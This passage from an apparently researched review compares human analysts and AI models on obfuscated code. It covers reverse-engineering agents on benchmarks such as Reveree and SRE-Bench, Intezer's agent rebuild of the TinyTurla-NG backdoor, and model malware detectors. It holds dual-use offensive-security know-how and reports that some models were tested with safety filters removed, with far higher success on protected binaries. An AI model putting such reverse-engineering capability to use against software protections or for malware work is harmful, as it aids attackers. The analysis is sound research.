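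### Misleading names and confident mistakes

Misleading names seem to hurt the models more than the students, who did about equally well with neutral and misleading names. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B scored 64.2% with neutral names and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3 lost about 10 points and Llama lost 11. Most of the best model's loss was in JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%.

The students gave too few answers, 106 with neutral names and 121 with misleading ones, to show that people trust wrong names less than these models do. By a rough calculation, their results are compatible with anything from a 13-point loss to a 12-point gain, so misleading names may well harm people as much as they harmed these models. Stronger models may not show the same loss. *When Names Disappear* tested much larger models on contest programs and found that misleading names did less harm than any other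 kind of renaming.

Le and colleagues also report that the most experienced students did best with misleading names, getting 55.6% right compared with 40.5% on the original code, and that no model showed such a gain. The researchers call these students experts and suggest that they rely less on names and more on code structure. The students were undergraduates who reported at least a year of experience with a language, and the 55.6% is 15 correct answers out of 27. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The result is too weak to show that experienced people read code differently from models, and it doesn't cover professional analysts.

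A confident wrong answer is more dangerous than a hesitant one, because nobody has an obvious reason to check it. Le and colleagues used their second set of problems to test whether misleading names make models confidently wrong. They measured confidence as the average log probability of the tokens in a model's response. This is equivalent to measuring perplexity, with lower perplexity meaning higher confidence. A response counted as highly confident if its score was at least one standard deviation above that model's average under the same conditions.

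For the responses to code with misleading names, they then used embeddings to measure how far the new names were in meaning from the originals. They also measured how disruptive the names were, meaning how much of the model's uncertainty while writing its response was concentrated on names.

| Responses | Number | Correct | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both (bottom fifth) | 202 | 31.7% | 5.0% |
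| Names far from the original meaning (top fifth) | 450 | 33.1% | 6.9% |
| Disruptive names (top fifth) | 450 | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| High on both | 80 | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Confident mistakes were most common, at 10%, when names were both disruptive and far from the original meaning. That is only 8 of 80 responses, though, so it is hard to distinguish from the 8.4% for disruptive names in general. The fall in accuracy, to 21.3%, is larger, but all 80 responses come from at most ten problems. This is because distance in meaning is the same for every response to a given problem, and the top fifth by distance contains only ten problems. A few problems that were hard for other reasons could produce the same result.

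Some of these mistakes may not be misreadings. Accuracy fell sharply among the most confident tenth of responses. Le and colleagues think this is because models got stuck repeating the same text, which makes each further token almost certain. Such a response would count as confident and wrong even if no name had misled the model.

Misleading names also did not make the models more confident in general. Compared with neutral names, they raised confidence in wrong answers on 24 of the 50 problems and lowered it on 26. The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (small models trained on its output) more often became more confident, while the coding models more often became less confident. Nguyen and colleagues recorded the students' speed and accuracy but not their confidence, so this result can't be compared with theirs.

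### Professionals and stronger models

The comparisons above involve undergraduates and small models. Some studies do include professionals or leading models, but on other kinds of code.

*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on unobfuscated Java. In an earlier study, 63 people, including professional developers, answered questions about Java snippets. Rong and colleagues gave the same questions to nine models, the newest from 2025, and also judged the models' understanding from summaries the models wrote. They conclude that models' understanding matches that of professional developers best and that of undergraduates worst. On one summary-based measure, GPT-4o's F1 agreement was 86.4% with professionals and 59.2% with undergraduates.

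These scores reflect how much each group understood more than how well the model matched it. On this measure, GPT-4o counted as understanding every snippet. For a model like that, F1 depends only on the share p of snippets that the people understood:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If professionals understood 76% of the snippets and undergraduates 42%, the formula gives F1 scores of 86.4% and 59.2%, even if the model can't tell one snippet from another. A fairer measure is how often a model scores a snippet that people understood above one they did not, where 50% is chance. When the models answered the same questions as the people, this was between 47% and 59% for all participants together. For professionals alone, the summaries gave between 59% and 71%, but only at the best cut-off for each model. This hints that models and professional developers find the same ordinary code hard, but the evidence is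 much weaker than the F1 scores suggest.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 48 human reverse engineers on two binaries, scoring their understanding of each out of seven points. The ten best people averaged 6.7 points on one and 5.5 on the other. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well. Leading models can therefore match skilled people at reading compiled code, at least on two small programs. The paper describes no obfuscation beyond compilation, and it compares total scores, not which points the people and models missed.

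In *CREBench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on code that was closer to obfuscated code. They gave eight models programs that encrypt their input, and awarded points for naming the cipher, finding the key, rewriting the code and recovering the input that the program accepts. In the hardest setting, the programs hid the constants that identify a cipher. A team of three experts scored 92.2 out of 100 on the 48 programs they analysed in this setting. GPT-5.4, the best model, scored 64.0 across all settings, including the easier ones.

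The models found it particularly hard to name the cipher when constants were hidden. Naming the cipher was also the difficult step for the experts, although they extracted the keys almost perfectly. The similarity is loose because it concerns steps of the task, not individual programs. Chen and colleagues left out professional obfuscators such as Tigress, partly because the resulting code is often too long for a model to take in.

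*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that many studies of binaries exclude obfuscated ones because they are difficult for models. No published study appears to have compared professional analysts with leading models on the same renamed or flattened code.

### Which kinds of resemblance have support

There is some evidence that people and models find the same code hard. Four small reasoning models tended to fail on the functions that students found hard, and a larger model's perplexity was highest in the confusing constructs that surprised readers most. Both correlations are modest and come from short snippets. They may differ for leading models, which would get nearly all of these functions right and so leave few failures to compare.

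Whether people and models miss the same code remains untested, and finding the same code difficult doesn't show that they do. Suppose two auditors each check 100 malicious functions. Both catch 90% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, and they agree perfectly on which half is hard. The number of functions that get past both could still be anywhere from 0, if each catches everything the other misses, to 30, if they miss exactly the same ones. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, about 13 get past both. Shared difficulty accounts for some of that overlap, since two auditors with the same overall accuracy and no shared difficulty would both miss only about 9.

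Researchers could use existing answers to measure whether models and students get the same questions wrong, because Le and colleagues collected 17,500 model answers on the same functions the students were given. Comparing each student's answers with a model's on the same 12 questions would show how often both were wrong, and the error-consistency measure of Geirhos and colleagues would correct for agreement expected by chance. Twelve questions are too few to judge one student, but the average over 50 students would be informative.

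The evidence for a shared cause is even weaker. Misleading names lowered some models' accuracy, but the student data are too thin to show whether they had the same effect on people. Token limits also hurt the models' performance, but the students had no similar limit. The wrong answers would be better evidence of a shared cause than accuracy. If models that fail on `fibfib` gave the same small numbers as the students, they would probably be guessing from the same cues. If they gave numbers close to 927, they would more likely have followed the steps and made an arithmetic mistake.

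## Model agents that use reverse-engineering tools

Most of the models described so far could only read the code. An agent can also decompile a program, run it and inspect the values inside it. Agents therefore work more like the students who attacked the car-racing game, since those students could also run the obfuscated program and watch what it did.

### What running the code adds

A debugger shows the value of every variable at a chosen point, so an agent doesn't have to work them out step by step. Once a packed program is running, the agent can read the unpacked code from memory. It can also test a guess before relying on it.

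The harmless function below takes a list of whole numbers. It seems to add some of them and subtract others.

```python
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n * (n + 1) % 2 == 1:
            result -= n
        else:
            result += n
    return result
```

An agent can add a line that counts how often the subtraction runs, then call the function on every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. The counter stays at zero, which suggests that the condition is an opaque predicate and the function is a plain sum. This gives the agent a claim to prove, and the proof is short because the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even.

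Without that proof, the test covers only the 2,001 numbers it used. Suppose a calendar function has a branch for years divisible by 100 but not by 400, which are not leap years. An agent that tried every year from 1901 to 2099 would never trigger this branch, because the only multiple of 100 in that range is 2000, which is also divisible by 400. The agent might then remove the branch as dead code, which would make the function wrong for 1900 and 2100.

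Random testing has a similar limit. If 1,000 random inputs never enter a branch, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of inputs do, since 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. That does not rule out a branch that somebody wrote to run on one particular input. Testing every input is rarely possible either. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion a second.

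Some programs also behave differently under observation. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes a malware family that avoids running its malicious branches in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching suspicious programs. An agent that saw only such a run could wrongly conclude that the program is harmless, even though its evidence from the run was accurate.

### Small practice programs

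*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave three models small programs that accept only a particular password, file or serial number. Each agent had a Linux machine without internet access, the standard analysis tools, five minutes and three submissions. The prompt instructed the agent to treat decompiler output as a hypothesis. Some tasks asked for a script that computes the right serial number for any username, and the graders tested it on usernames the agent hadn't seen.

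Twelve of the programs were new, and eight were public exercises whose solutions may be online. The table shows how many each model solved.

| Model | Easier new programs (6) | Harder new programs (6) | Public exercises (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

These results can't show which kinds of obfuscation agents find hard, because each technique appears in only one new program. Only two of the six harder programs are clearly obfuscated. One puts its checks behind opaque predicates, and the other keeps its checking data encrypted until the program runs. The other four are hard because of cryptography, an awkward checksum, or the extra code that Rust and Go add to a binary. GPT-5.5 failed on just one of the six, so it solved at least one of the two obfuscated programs. The other models may have failed on both.

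The new programs are also tiny, with between 17 and 54 lines of source code.

### Where agents stall

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded how often agents succeeded and where they got stuck. The team gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models 88 challenges from capture-the-flag contests, where players recover hidden text, the flag, from a program. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, and 61 from NYU-CTF, a harder collection. Every model had the same tools, with one attempt and a $3 budget per challenge.

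With the standard prompt, solve rates ranged from 44.7% for the Codex version of GPT-5.3 to 62.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. The margin of error on each is about ten points, so the order of the models in between means little. The difference between the two collections is much clearer, with the four most thoroughly tested models solving 82–93% of the picoCTF challenges but only 28–48% of the NYU-CTF ones.

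The researchers divided each run into eight stages, based on observational studies of human analysts. They could use simple rules to check the record of tool use for some stages, such as building a solver (a script that computes the answer). For stages that require understanding, a language model judged the agent's notes and actions but was not shown whether the run had succeeded. One of the researchers checked 15 runs by hand and agreed with 53 of the model's 60 verdicts. In six of the seven disagreements, the model's verdict was too strict.

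The next table gives the share of NYU-CTF runs that reached each stage.

| Stage | Solved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the file type and any protection | 100% | 99% |
| Disassemble or decompile the program | 64% | 82% |
| Follow the relevant control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Name the algorithm | 44% | 21% |
| State the conditions a valid input must meet | 49% | 19% |
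| Build a solver | 81% | 54% |
| Produce the flag | 100% | 0% |

Failed runs decompiled the program more often than successful ones and followed the control flow equally often, but they recognised the algorithm less often. More than half of the failed runs still built a solver. Only 19% had stated the conditions for a valid input, so at least 35% built a solver without stating them.

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that comprehension is the bottleneck, which fits these figures. But half of the solved runs didn't state the conditions either. Some agents may have found a shortcut, and others may have understood the program without writing it down, so the table shows only the understanding that agents demonstrated. On picoCTF, failed runs reached most analysis stages more often than solved runs did, probably because the easy challenges could be solved without much analysis.

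Agents solved few of the challenges they had failed when given a larger budget or told to persist. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 turned 14% of Opus 4.7's 28 failures and 10% of GPT-5's 29 into successes. Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, and prompts telling it to persist turned 10–15% of them into successes. More reasoning effort gave mixed results. Opus 4.7's solve rate on NYU-CTF fell from 51.7% at low effort to 44.8% at the highest setting, a difference of about four challenges, while Codex and GPT-5 did best at the highest setting.

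Benkraouda and colleagues take this as evidence of "a competence limit rather than a resource limit", but the experiment is too narrow to establish that. Two extra dollars is a small increase, and a much larger one might have led to more solved challenges. On the other hand, some of the challenges solved with the extra money might have been solved on a second attempt with the old budget, and the researchers report no such reruns.

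### Separating analysis from memory

Contest solutions are often public, so an agent can succeed by remembering one. Benkraouda and colleagues first gave models only each challenge's description and asked for the flag. Opus 4.7 gave 2 of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%), which is hard to explain except by memory. On NYU-CTF, no model gave an exact flag, and at most 3.3% of answers shared four or more consecutive characters with the correct one.

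The researchers then reran the challenges that a model had solved, renaming them or paraphrasing their descriptions but leaving the task unchanged. On picoCTF, solve rates fell by at most 5 points. On NYU-CTF, they fell by 8 points for Opus 4.7, by 13 to 19 for Codex and by 25 to 30 for GPT-5.

Luck is a likelier explanation for these drops than lost memory cues. The test included only challenges that the model had solved on its single attempt. Some of those successes were lucky, especially on hard challenges, so an unchanged rerun would have lost some of them too. If lost memory cues had caused the drops, they should have been larger on picoCTF, where models remembered flags. Most successes survived the new wording, but the test can't rule out that a model recognised the program itself, whose code stayed the same.

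### Does this resemble human failure?

The stages at which the agents fail are limited evidence of whether they fail where human analysts do. The researchers took those stages from accounts of how people work, so any agent that fails will appear to fail at a step in the human process. Nobody has scored people on the same challenges with the same stages.

Agents and people behaved similarly in some ways. In failed runs, agents repeated commands and went back over the whole program, while in successful runs they moved from analysis to writing a solver. In the experiment by Mantovani and colleagues, people who kept returning to code they had already seen also took longer to finish. Agents may have repeated themselves more in failed runs partly because those runs were longer, with a median of 12.2 minutes on NYU-CTF compared with 1.9 for solved ones. Half of all failed runs ended because the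 budget ran out, much as many students ran out of time.

These similarities concern only visible failures, since an agent without a valid flag has plainly not finished.

### Larger programs, half of them protected

To avoid memorisation, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, wrote new programs and kept them private. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours on the benchmark, SRE-Bench. Its 19 programs average about 16,900 lines and include games, file compressors, network software, inert imitations of malware, and firmware for an imaginary chip. The team, which included OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, built 262 binaries from these programs, each with six automatically graded tasks. For a compressor, for example, the agent must write a program that recovers the original files exactly.

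The benchmark has 128 binaries with added protection, 128 without it, and six firmware binaries with protection of their own. Even without added protection, half of the 128 binaries have lost their function names, and the games encode their text in every version. Most of the added protections resemble packing, because they keep code encrypted until it runs and interfere with debuggers. Spence and colleagues label only 5 of the 44 added protections as obfuscation and string deception, so the results provide little evidence about flattening or opaque predicates.

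According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI describes these figures as shares of tasks, but in the SRE-Bench paper a binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks for that binary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came close to Astra, with 82.1% and 98.1%.

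The companies ran these tests without safety filters or budget caps. Spence and colleagues also tested publicly available models with filters on and at most 500 steps and six hours per binary. Under these limits, Astra solved 149 of the 181 binaries for which it produced a gradable result, and Sol 80 of 254. Astra has so few gradable results mainly because it often refused on security grounds. OpenAI's comparison table also lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%, which matches the model's result under the public limits, so it isn't comparable with the 88.0% beside it.

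Astra solved 191 binaries on all four attempts, 69 on one to three attempts and 2 on none. The 69 count as solved if success means at least one correct answer in four attempts, but anyone without the private grader would have to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Spence and colleagues did not test whether an agent can do this.

Sol failed repeatedly on the same binaries, whereas most of Astra's failures were on binaries that it solved on another attempt. Sol solved 68.7% of the binaries within four attempts, leaving nearly a third unsolved. If its chance of success had been 56% on every binary, it would have solved about 96%.

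### What protection cost

The effect of protection depended heavily on the model and the conditions. In the table, results under public limits are the average number of tasks completed out of six, and the other results are the share of binaries fully solved in one attempt. The last column averages the published results for the eight combinations of protections.

| Model | Public limits, unprotected | Public limits, protected | No limits, unprotected | No limits, protected |
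|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | 63.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (public) / Mythos 5.1 (no limits) | 5.33 | 0.32 | 53.9% | 51.8% |

The last row is the most surprising, because OpenAI describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards, so the two should be nearly the same model. Under public limits, Fable averaged only 0.32 of the six tasks on protected binaries. Without limits, Mythos fully solved 51.8% of them, so it averaged at least 3.1 tasks, about ten times as many. The two tests also used different agent software, so it isn't clear whether the filters, the caps or the software made the difference. But the 0.32 evidently doesn't measure what the underlying model can do with protected code.

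Protecting binaries raised Astra's costs more than it reduced the model's accuracy. Each task Astra completed cost 1.5 times as much on protected binaries as on unprotected ones, compared with 3.4 times for Sol and 9 to 35 times for weaker models.

Spence and colleagues say that agents' failures differ from those of human analysts. Compiler optimisation, which rearranges code to make it faster, and static linking, which copies library code into the binary, traditionally hinder people but hardly affected the four strongest models. Removing function names lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50–71%. It lowered the scores of Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by only 10–15%, and did not lower Astra's.

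The contrast with people is weak because no human analysts attempted the benchmark. Dependence on names is the best-supported human weakness in studies of obfuscated code, so the weaker agents are more like people in this respect. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, suggests that optimisation's lack of effect on the agents shows they rely on pattern matching instead of real reasoning, but it could equally show that they read low-level code well. The lab's summary predates Astra's results and still lists 31.5% as the best rate for fully solved binaries.

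### Why the "competence limit" and the 99% can both be right

The newest models in Reveree are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and those in SRE-Bench are at least a generation newer. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 new programs in CrackMeBench but only 10 of the 262 binaries in SRE-Bench under public limits, so SRE-Bench is not an easier test on which older models would also have scored well. Reveree may have described a real limit of its models that later models overcame within months.

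The size of the program explains much of GPT-5.5's drop in performance. Spence and colleagues gave the model a similar task on three unprotected compressors, each compiled in eight ways. It solved all eight versions of a new program of about 1,100 lines and all eight of a public program with about 200 lines changed. It solved only three versions of a full-sized private compressor, at roughly 15 times the cost of the 1,100-line program. A large program is evidently much easier for the model when most of the code is already familiar.

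Resources also differed. The agents in Reveree had one attempt and $3, or $5 in the follow-up. Under SRE-Bench's public limits, Astra spent an average of $13.50 per binary and Sol $42.50. In the tests without limits, raising Sol's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its success in a single attempt from 5.8% to 55.8%, while it wrote about eight times as much text. At least for Sol, the failures at medium effort were largely due to limited reasoning effort rather than a lack of competence.

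Vals AI's *SRE Bench*, the benchmark's public results page, reports that the most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never solved. Hard programs are expensive to attempt whether or not the agent succeeds, so comparing programs can't show how much extra effort helps. Access to tools doesn't explain why some agents did better than others, because every model had the same toolkit and almost every run used a disassembler or decompiler.

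### Rebuilding shipped programs

Benchmarks usually require a narrow result, such as a password or a decoder. In November 2026, the security company Intezer reported using agents for a broader task, writing new source code for three existing programs (Zorz, 2026, *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*). The programs were the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that gives an attacker access to a computer.

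Intezer judged the backdoor the hardest of the three and published the most detail about it. GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work, with Kimi K3 in three supporting roles, and the agents wrote about 3,100 lines. The compiled result has 1,072 functions, and the original has 1,041. BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of binaries, matched 1,034 of the original functions and calculated an overall similarity of 92.8%.

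The researchers acknowledged that this measures structure, and they checked behaviour separately by comparing each rebuilt function with its original in a readable translation of machine code. This check is stricter than structural similarity, but as Zorz describes it, it compares the code without running both programs on the same inputs. Its reliability therefore depends on how well it detects small differences, such as a changed constant.

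The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for the researchers to add a text autocomplete feature. Slack is a less complete test of recovery because its server isn't available to download, so the agents wrote a substitute from observed network traffic and public documentation. The rebuilt Finder still has gaps, for example in how it handles files that exist only online.

Intezer's demonstration shows that agents can sometimes rebuild substantial programs. It doesn't establish a success rate, because Intezer chose the programs and reported three cases. The company also did not publish how long the work took or what it cost. Slack and Finder are well-known products with public documentation, which gave the agents help that an analyst with an unknown binary wouldn't have.

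Intezer advises software companies to protect their code with encryption and obfuscation, which it says "raise the bar" for agents. Sol, the model that directed Intezer's work, solved fewer protected binaries than unprotected ones in SRE-Bench, which gives the advice some support for that model. For Astra, similar protections mostly increased the cost of the analysis.

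## Model verdicts on whether obfuscated code is malicious

A security team that receives a suspicious file usually wants to know whether it is malicious before anyone spends days working out every step. Judging this is a different task from understanding the code, because the same behaviour can be harmless in one program and malicious in another. For example, a backup tool is supposed to copy private files to a remote server, but a calculator that does so is probably stealing them. A model can therefore understand what the code does and still get the verdict wrong. It can also get the verdict right without understanding the code, by relying on a clue that is common in malware.

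### Obfuscation as a clue

Obfuscation is the most obvious clue of this kind, but legitimate products use it too. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, which introduces a malware-classification agent, cites protection against reverse engineering as an example of behaviour that doesn't clearly show whether a file is malicious.

Models are good at noticing obfuscation. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) found that language models recognised obfuscation in Smali, a text form of compiled Android code, much better than conventional analysis tools did. The experiment didn't test malware detection, but a model that notices obfuscation this easily could also judge code malicious because it is obfuscated.

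Suppose a test contains 100 malicious files, 80 of them obfuscated, and 100 benign files, 10 of them obfuscated. A judge who flags every obfuscated file gets a recall of 80% and a precision of 89% (80 of 90 alarms) without reading any of the code. If the benign files were commercial products and 60 of them were obfuscated, recall would stay at 80%, but precision would fall to 57%.

Earlier reports about a sample can also give away the answer. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) advises analysts to hide them from an agent, because it may reuse the reports' conclusions.

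### Python packages before and after obfuscation

A fairer test obfuscates malicious and benign code in the same way. Guo, Song and colleagues did this in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), using packages from PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. Their ordinary test set had 1,000 malicious packages and 1,000 popular benign ones. For the obfuscated set, they ran 1,041 malicious and 1,019 benign packages through a tool that replaces names with random strings, flattens control flow and encodes text.

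They compared several kinds of detector. GuardDog uses hand-written rules, and MalGuard uses a classifier trained on features of the code. SocketAI uses language models, as does IntelGuard, which Guo and colleagues built. They also asked GPT-4o-mini for verdicts without a supporting system. In the table, "false alarms" means the share of benign packages that were flagged. Most of those rates, and the approximate figures for GPT-4o-mini, are calculated from the published results. Each cell gives the result on original code, then on obfuscated code.

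| Detector | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 82.2% → 78.8% | 91.5% → 97.2% | 7.6% → 2.4% |
| MalGuard (best version) | 89.6% → 71.6% | 99.9% → 99.5% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| SocketAI | 87.1% → 87.4% | 93.1% → 82.3% | 6.5% → 19.2% |
| IntelGuard | 98.5% → 97.3% | 99.5% → 95.8% | 0.5% → 4.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | about 96% → 15% | about 98% → 64% | 2.1% → about 9% |

SocketAI caught as much malware as before, but its false alarms tripled. MalGuard raised almost no false alarms but missed many more malicious packages.

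Guo and colleagues say SocketAI got worse because random names replaced useful cues, such as `execute_backdoor`. But losing incriminating names should have lowered recall, which didn't fall. More likely, the obfuscation removed names that made benign code look harmless, or SocketAI treated the obfuscation itself as suspicious. The test changed names, structure and text together, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

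GPT-4o-mini missed 85% of the obfuscated malware, while the larger GPT-4o flagged 62% of the obfuscated benign packages. Apparently, not all models treat obfuscation as evidence of malware. GPT-4o-mini may have classified code as harmless because it recognised nothing in it. Missed malware is harder to notice than a false alarm because unflagged files don't get reviewed.

IntelGuard did best. It extracts the code around sensitive operations, such as running commands or opening network connections, and describes in words what each piece does. It then looks up similar malicious code that human experts have explained in published reports, and a language model judges whether the behaviour fits what the package is supposed to do. Experts often make the same comparison. In 58% of the 7,889 expert explanations that Guo and colleagues analysed, the reason for suspicion was behaviour that contradicted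 the package's purpose, such as a charting library that gives an outsider remote control of the computer.

The researchers attribute IntelGuard's advantage over a model working alone to this expert knowledge. But IntelGuard used GPT-4.1-mini, while the model working alone was GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expert knowledge. SocketAI also used GPT-4.1-mini for its main analysis and caught 87% of the obfuscated malware without the expert reports, so the reports can't explain the whole difference between 15% and 97%.

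IntelGuard's false alarms also rose, from 5 packages to 44. Part of the reason may be that IntelGuard and SocketAI both flag a whole package if any one part of it looks malicious. If a package has n parts and each has an independent chance f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a benign package has 20 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is 18%. When one flagged part is enough to flag the package, a small increase in the false alarm rate for each part can therefore cause a large increase in the rate for packages.

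Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, found a similar rise in false alarms on 40 C functions, half of them safe and half with a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). After flattening and similar changes, the share of safe functions correctly cleared fell from 75% to 25% for GPT-4o, from 60% to 35% for Gemini Flash 2.5, and from 60% to 30% for Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's title refers to malware detection, but most vulnerabilities are accidents, so these aren't verdicts on malice. There were only 20 safe functions, so each one counts for five percentage points.

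The models in both experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well raise fewer false alarms, but a model that understands code better may still treat obfuscation as evidence that the code is malicious.

### When the verdict is right but the evidence is wrong

An analyst who receives an alarm needs to know which part of the code caused it. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on both the verdict and the evidence for it, using packages they had not obfuscated themselves.

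The models' average F1 scores for judging whether code was malicious ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. They caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. This part of the experiment used only 10 malicious files and 93 benign ones, so each missed malicious file lowered recall by ten percentage points.

The test of evidence was much larger, with 370 malicious packages. Models had to identify which of 47 known signs of malicious behaviour each package contained. Their weighted F1 score was 0.69 for the broad category and 0.48 for the specific sign. They recognised signs that look the same in every program, but missed those that depend on context or on what the author intended. They also reported signs that weren't there. Ryan and colleagues conclude that models should be used to pick out suspicious packages for people to review, not to explain what a malicious package does.

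*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can read a malicious script, without running it, and extract the details that defenders act on, such as the web addresses it contacts and the files it creates. Leading models did well when those details were visible in the script but struggled when they had to reconstruct them. A model could therefore correctly call an obfuscated script malicious but miss the address that defenders need to block.

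### When malware is rare

Half the packages in Guo and colleagues' test were malicious. Malware is much rarer in most real collections, where even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose 1 program in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 90% of malicious programs (its recall) and 1% of benign ones. Out of 100,000 programs, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are correct.

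In general, if π is the share of programs that are malicious, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms in this example to be correct, the detector could flag only about 0.09% of benign programs, or one in 1,100.

Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 benign packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, IntelGuard's precision would be about 73% on original code and 24% on obfuscated code, compared with 99.5% and 95.8% in the balanced test. SocketAI's would be about 16% and 6%. The figures for obfuscated code are a worst case because they would apply only if every package on PyPI were obfuscated.

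According to *One Detector Fits All* (2025), PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false alarms. The paper's own detector, tuned to flag about 0.1% of benign packages, caught 92 malicious packages in 37 days and raised 81 false alarms. Slightly more than half of its alarms were real, and maintainers could manage two false ones a day. With this tuning, however, the detector missed 57% of the malicious packages.

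On October 18, 2025, VirusTotal (2025), which scans files uploaded by the public, received 9,981 programs for Apple computers that were new to the service. It analyzed them all with Google's Gemini, without giving the model antivirus results or other outside information. If every program were benign and the system flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to review about 100 false alarms from one day and one type of file.

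### Microsoft's Project Ire

Project Ire is an agent that reverse-engineers a file using decompilers and other tools, then classifies it as malicious or benign. It keeps a log of the evidence for each claim in its report, and a separate tool checks the claims against that log. In one example that Microsoft published, the agent correctly identified a program that shuts down antivirus software but misread one function as a defence against debuggers, a claim the checking tool marked as unsupported.

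Microsoft reports two tests:

| | Public Windows drivers | Files awaiting expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Benign files flagged | 2% | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows communicate with hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers have used, and the benign ones from Windows Update. Microsoft's current *Project Ire* page describes these driver results as coming from early tests.

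The other, much harder test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated systems could classify, all created after the models' training data ended. Project Ire found only about a quarter of the malware among them. Obfuscation may have contributed to this low detection rate, but Microsoft does not say how many of the files were obfuscated. The public drivers may have been easier partly because descriptions of them were in the models' training data.

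The precision of 0.89 is a good result for this queue, but it depends on how much of the queue was malicious. Microsoft doesn't give the proportion, but the other figures imply it. If there were b benign files for each malicious one, then

0.26 / (0.26 + 0.04b) = 0.89

which gives b ≈ 0.8. About 55% of the files were therefore malicious. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on a collection where 1 file in 1,000 was malicious, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Project Ire's results make sense for files that other tools have already failed to classify, but not for scanning everything.

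The same arithmetic shows that although a flag from Project Ire was strong evidence that a file was malicious, the lack of a flag was almost no evidence that it was benign. For every 100 malicious files there were about 80 benign ones, and the agent did not flag 74 of the malicious files and about 77 of the benign ones. So roughly half of the unflagged files were malicious, only slightly less than the share in the whole queue.

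None of this shows how Project Ire compares with human analysts, because Microsoft did not publish their error rates on the same files.

### Finding backdoors in ordinary programs

Malware can also be a small addition to an otherwise legitimate program. BinaryAudit, a benchmark by the company Quesma, tests whether agents can find such additions. The researchers planted backdoors, such as a hidden way for an outsider to run commands, in open-source network programs, then compiled the programs and gave them to agents without the source code (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*). In most tasks, the agent had to locate the function containing the backdoor as well as give a verdict, which makes lucky guesses unlikely.

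Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists results for 26 models, the newest from spring 2026. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 49% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, extra-high effort | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 18% |
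| GPT-5.2-Codex | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% |

More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score from 9% to 46%. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better, given how much they improved on other tests with binaries.

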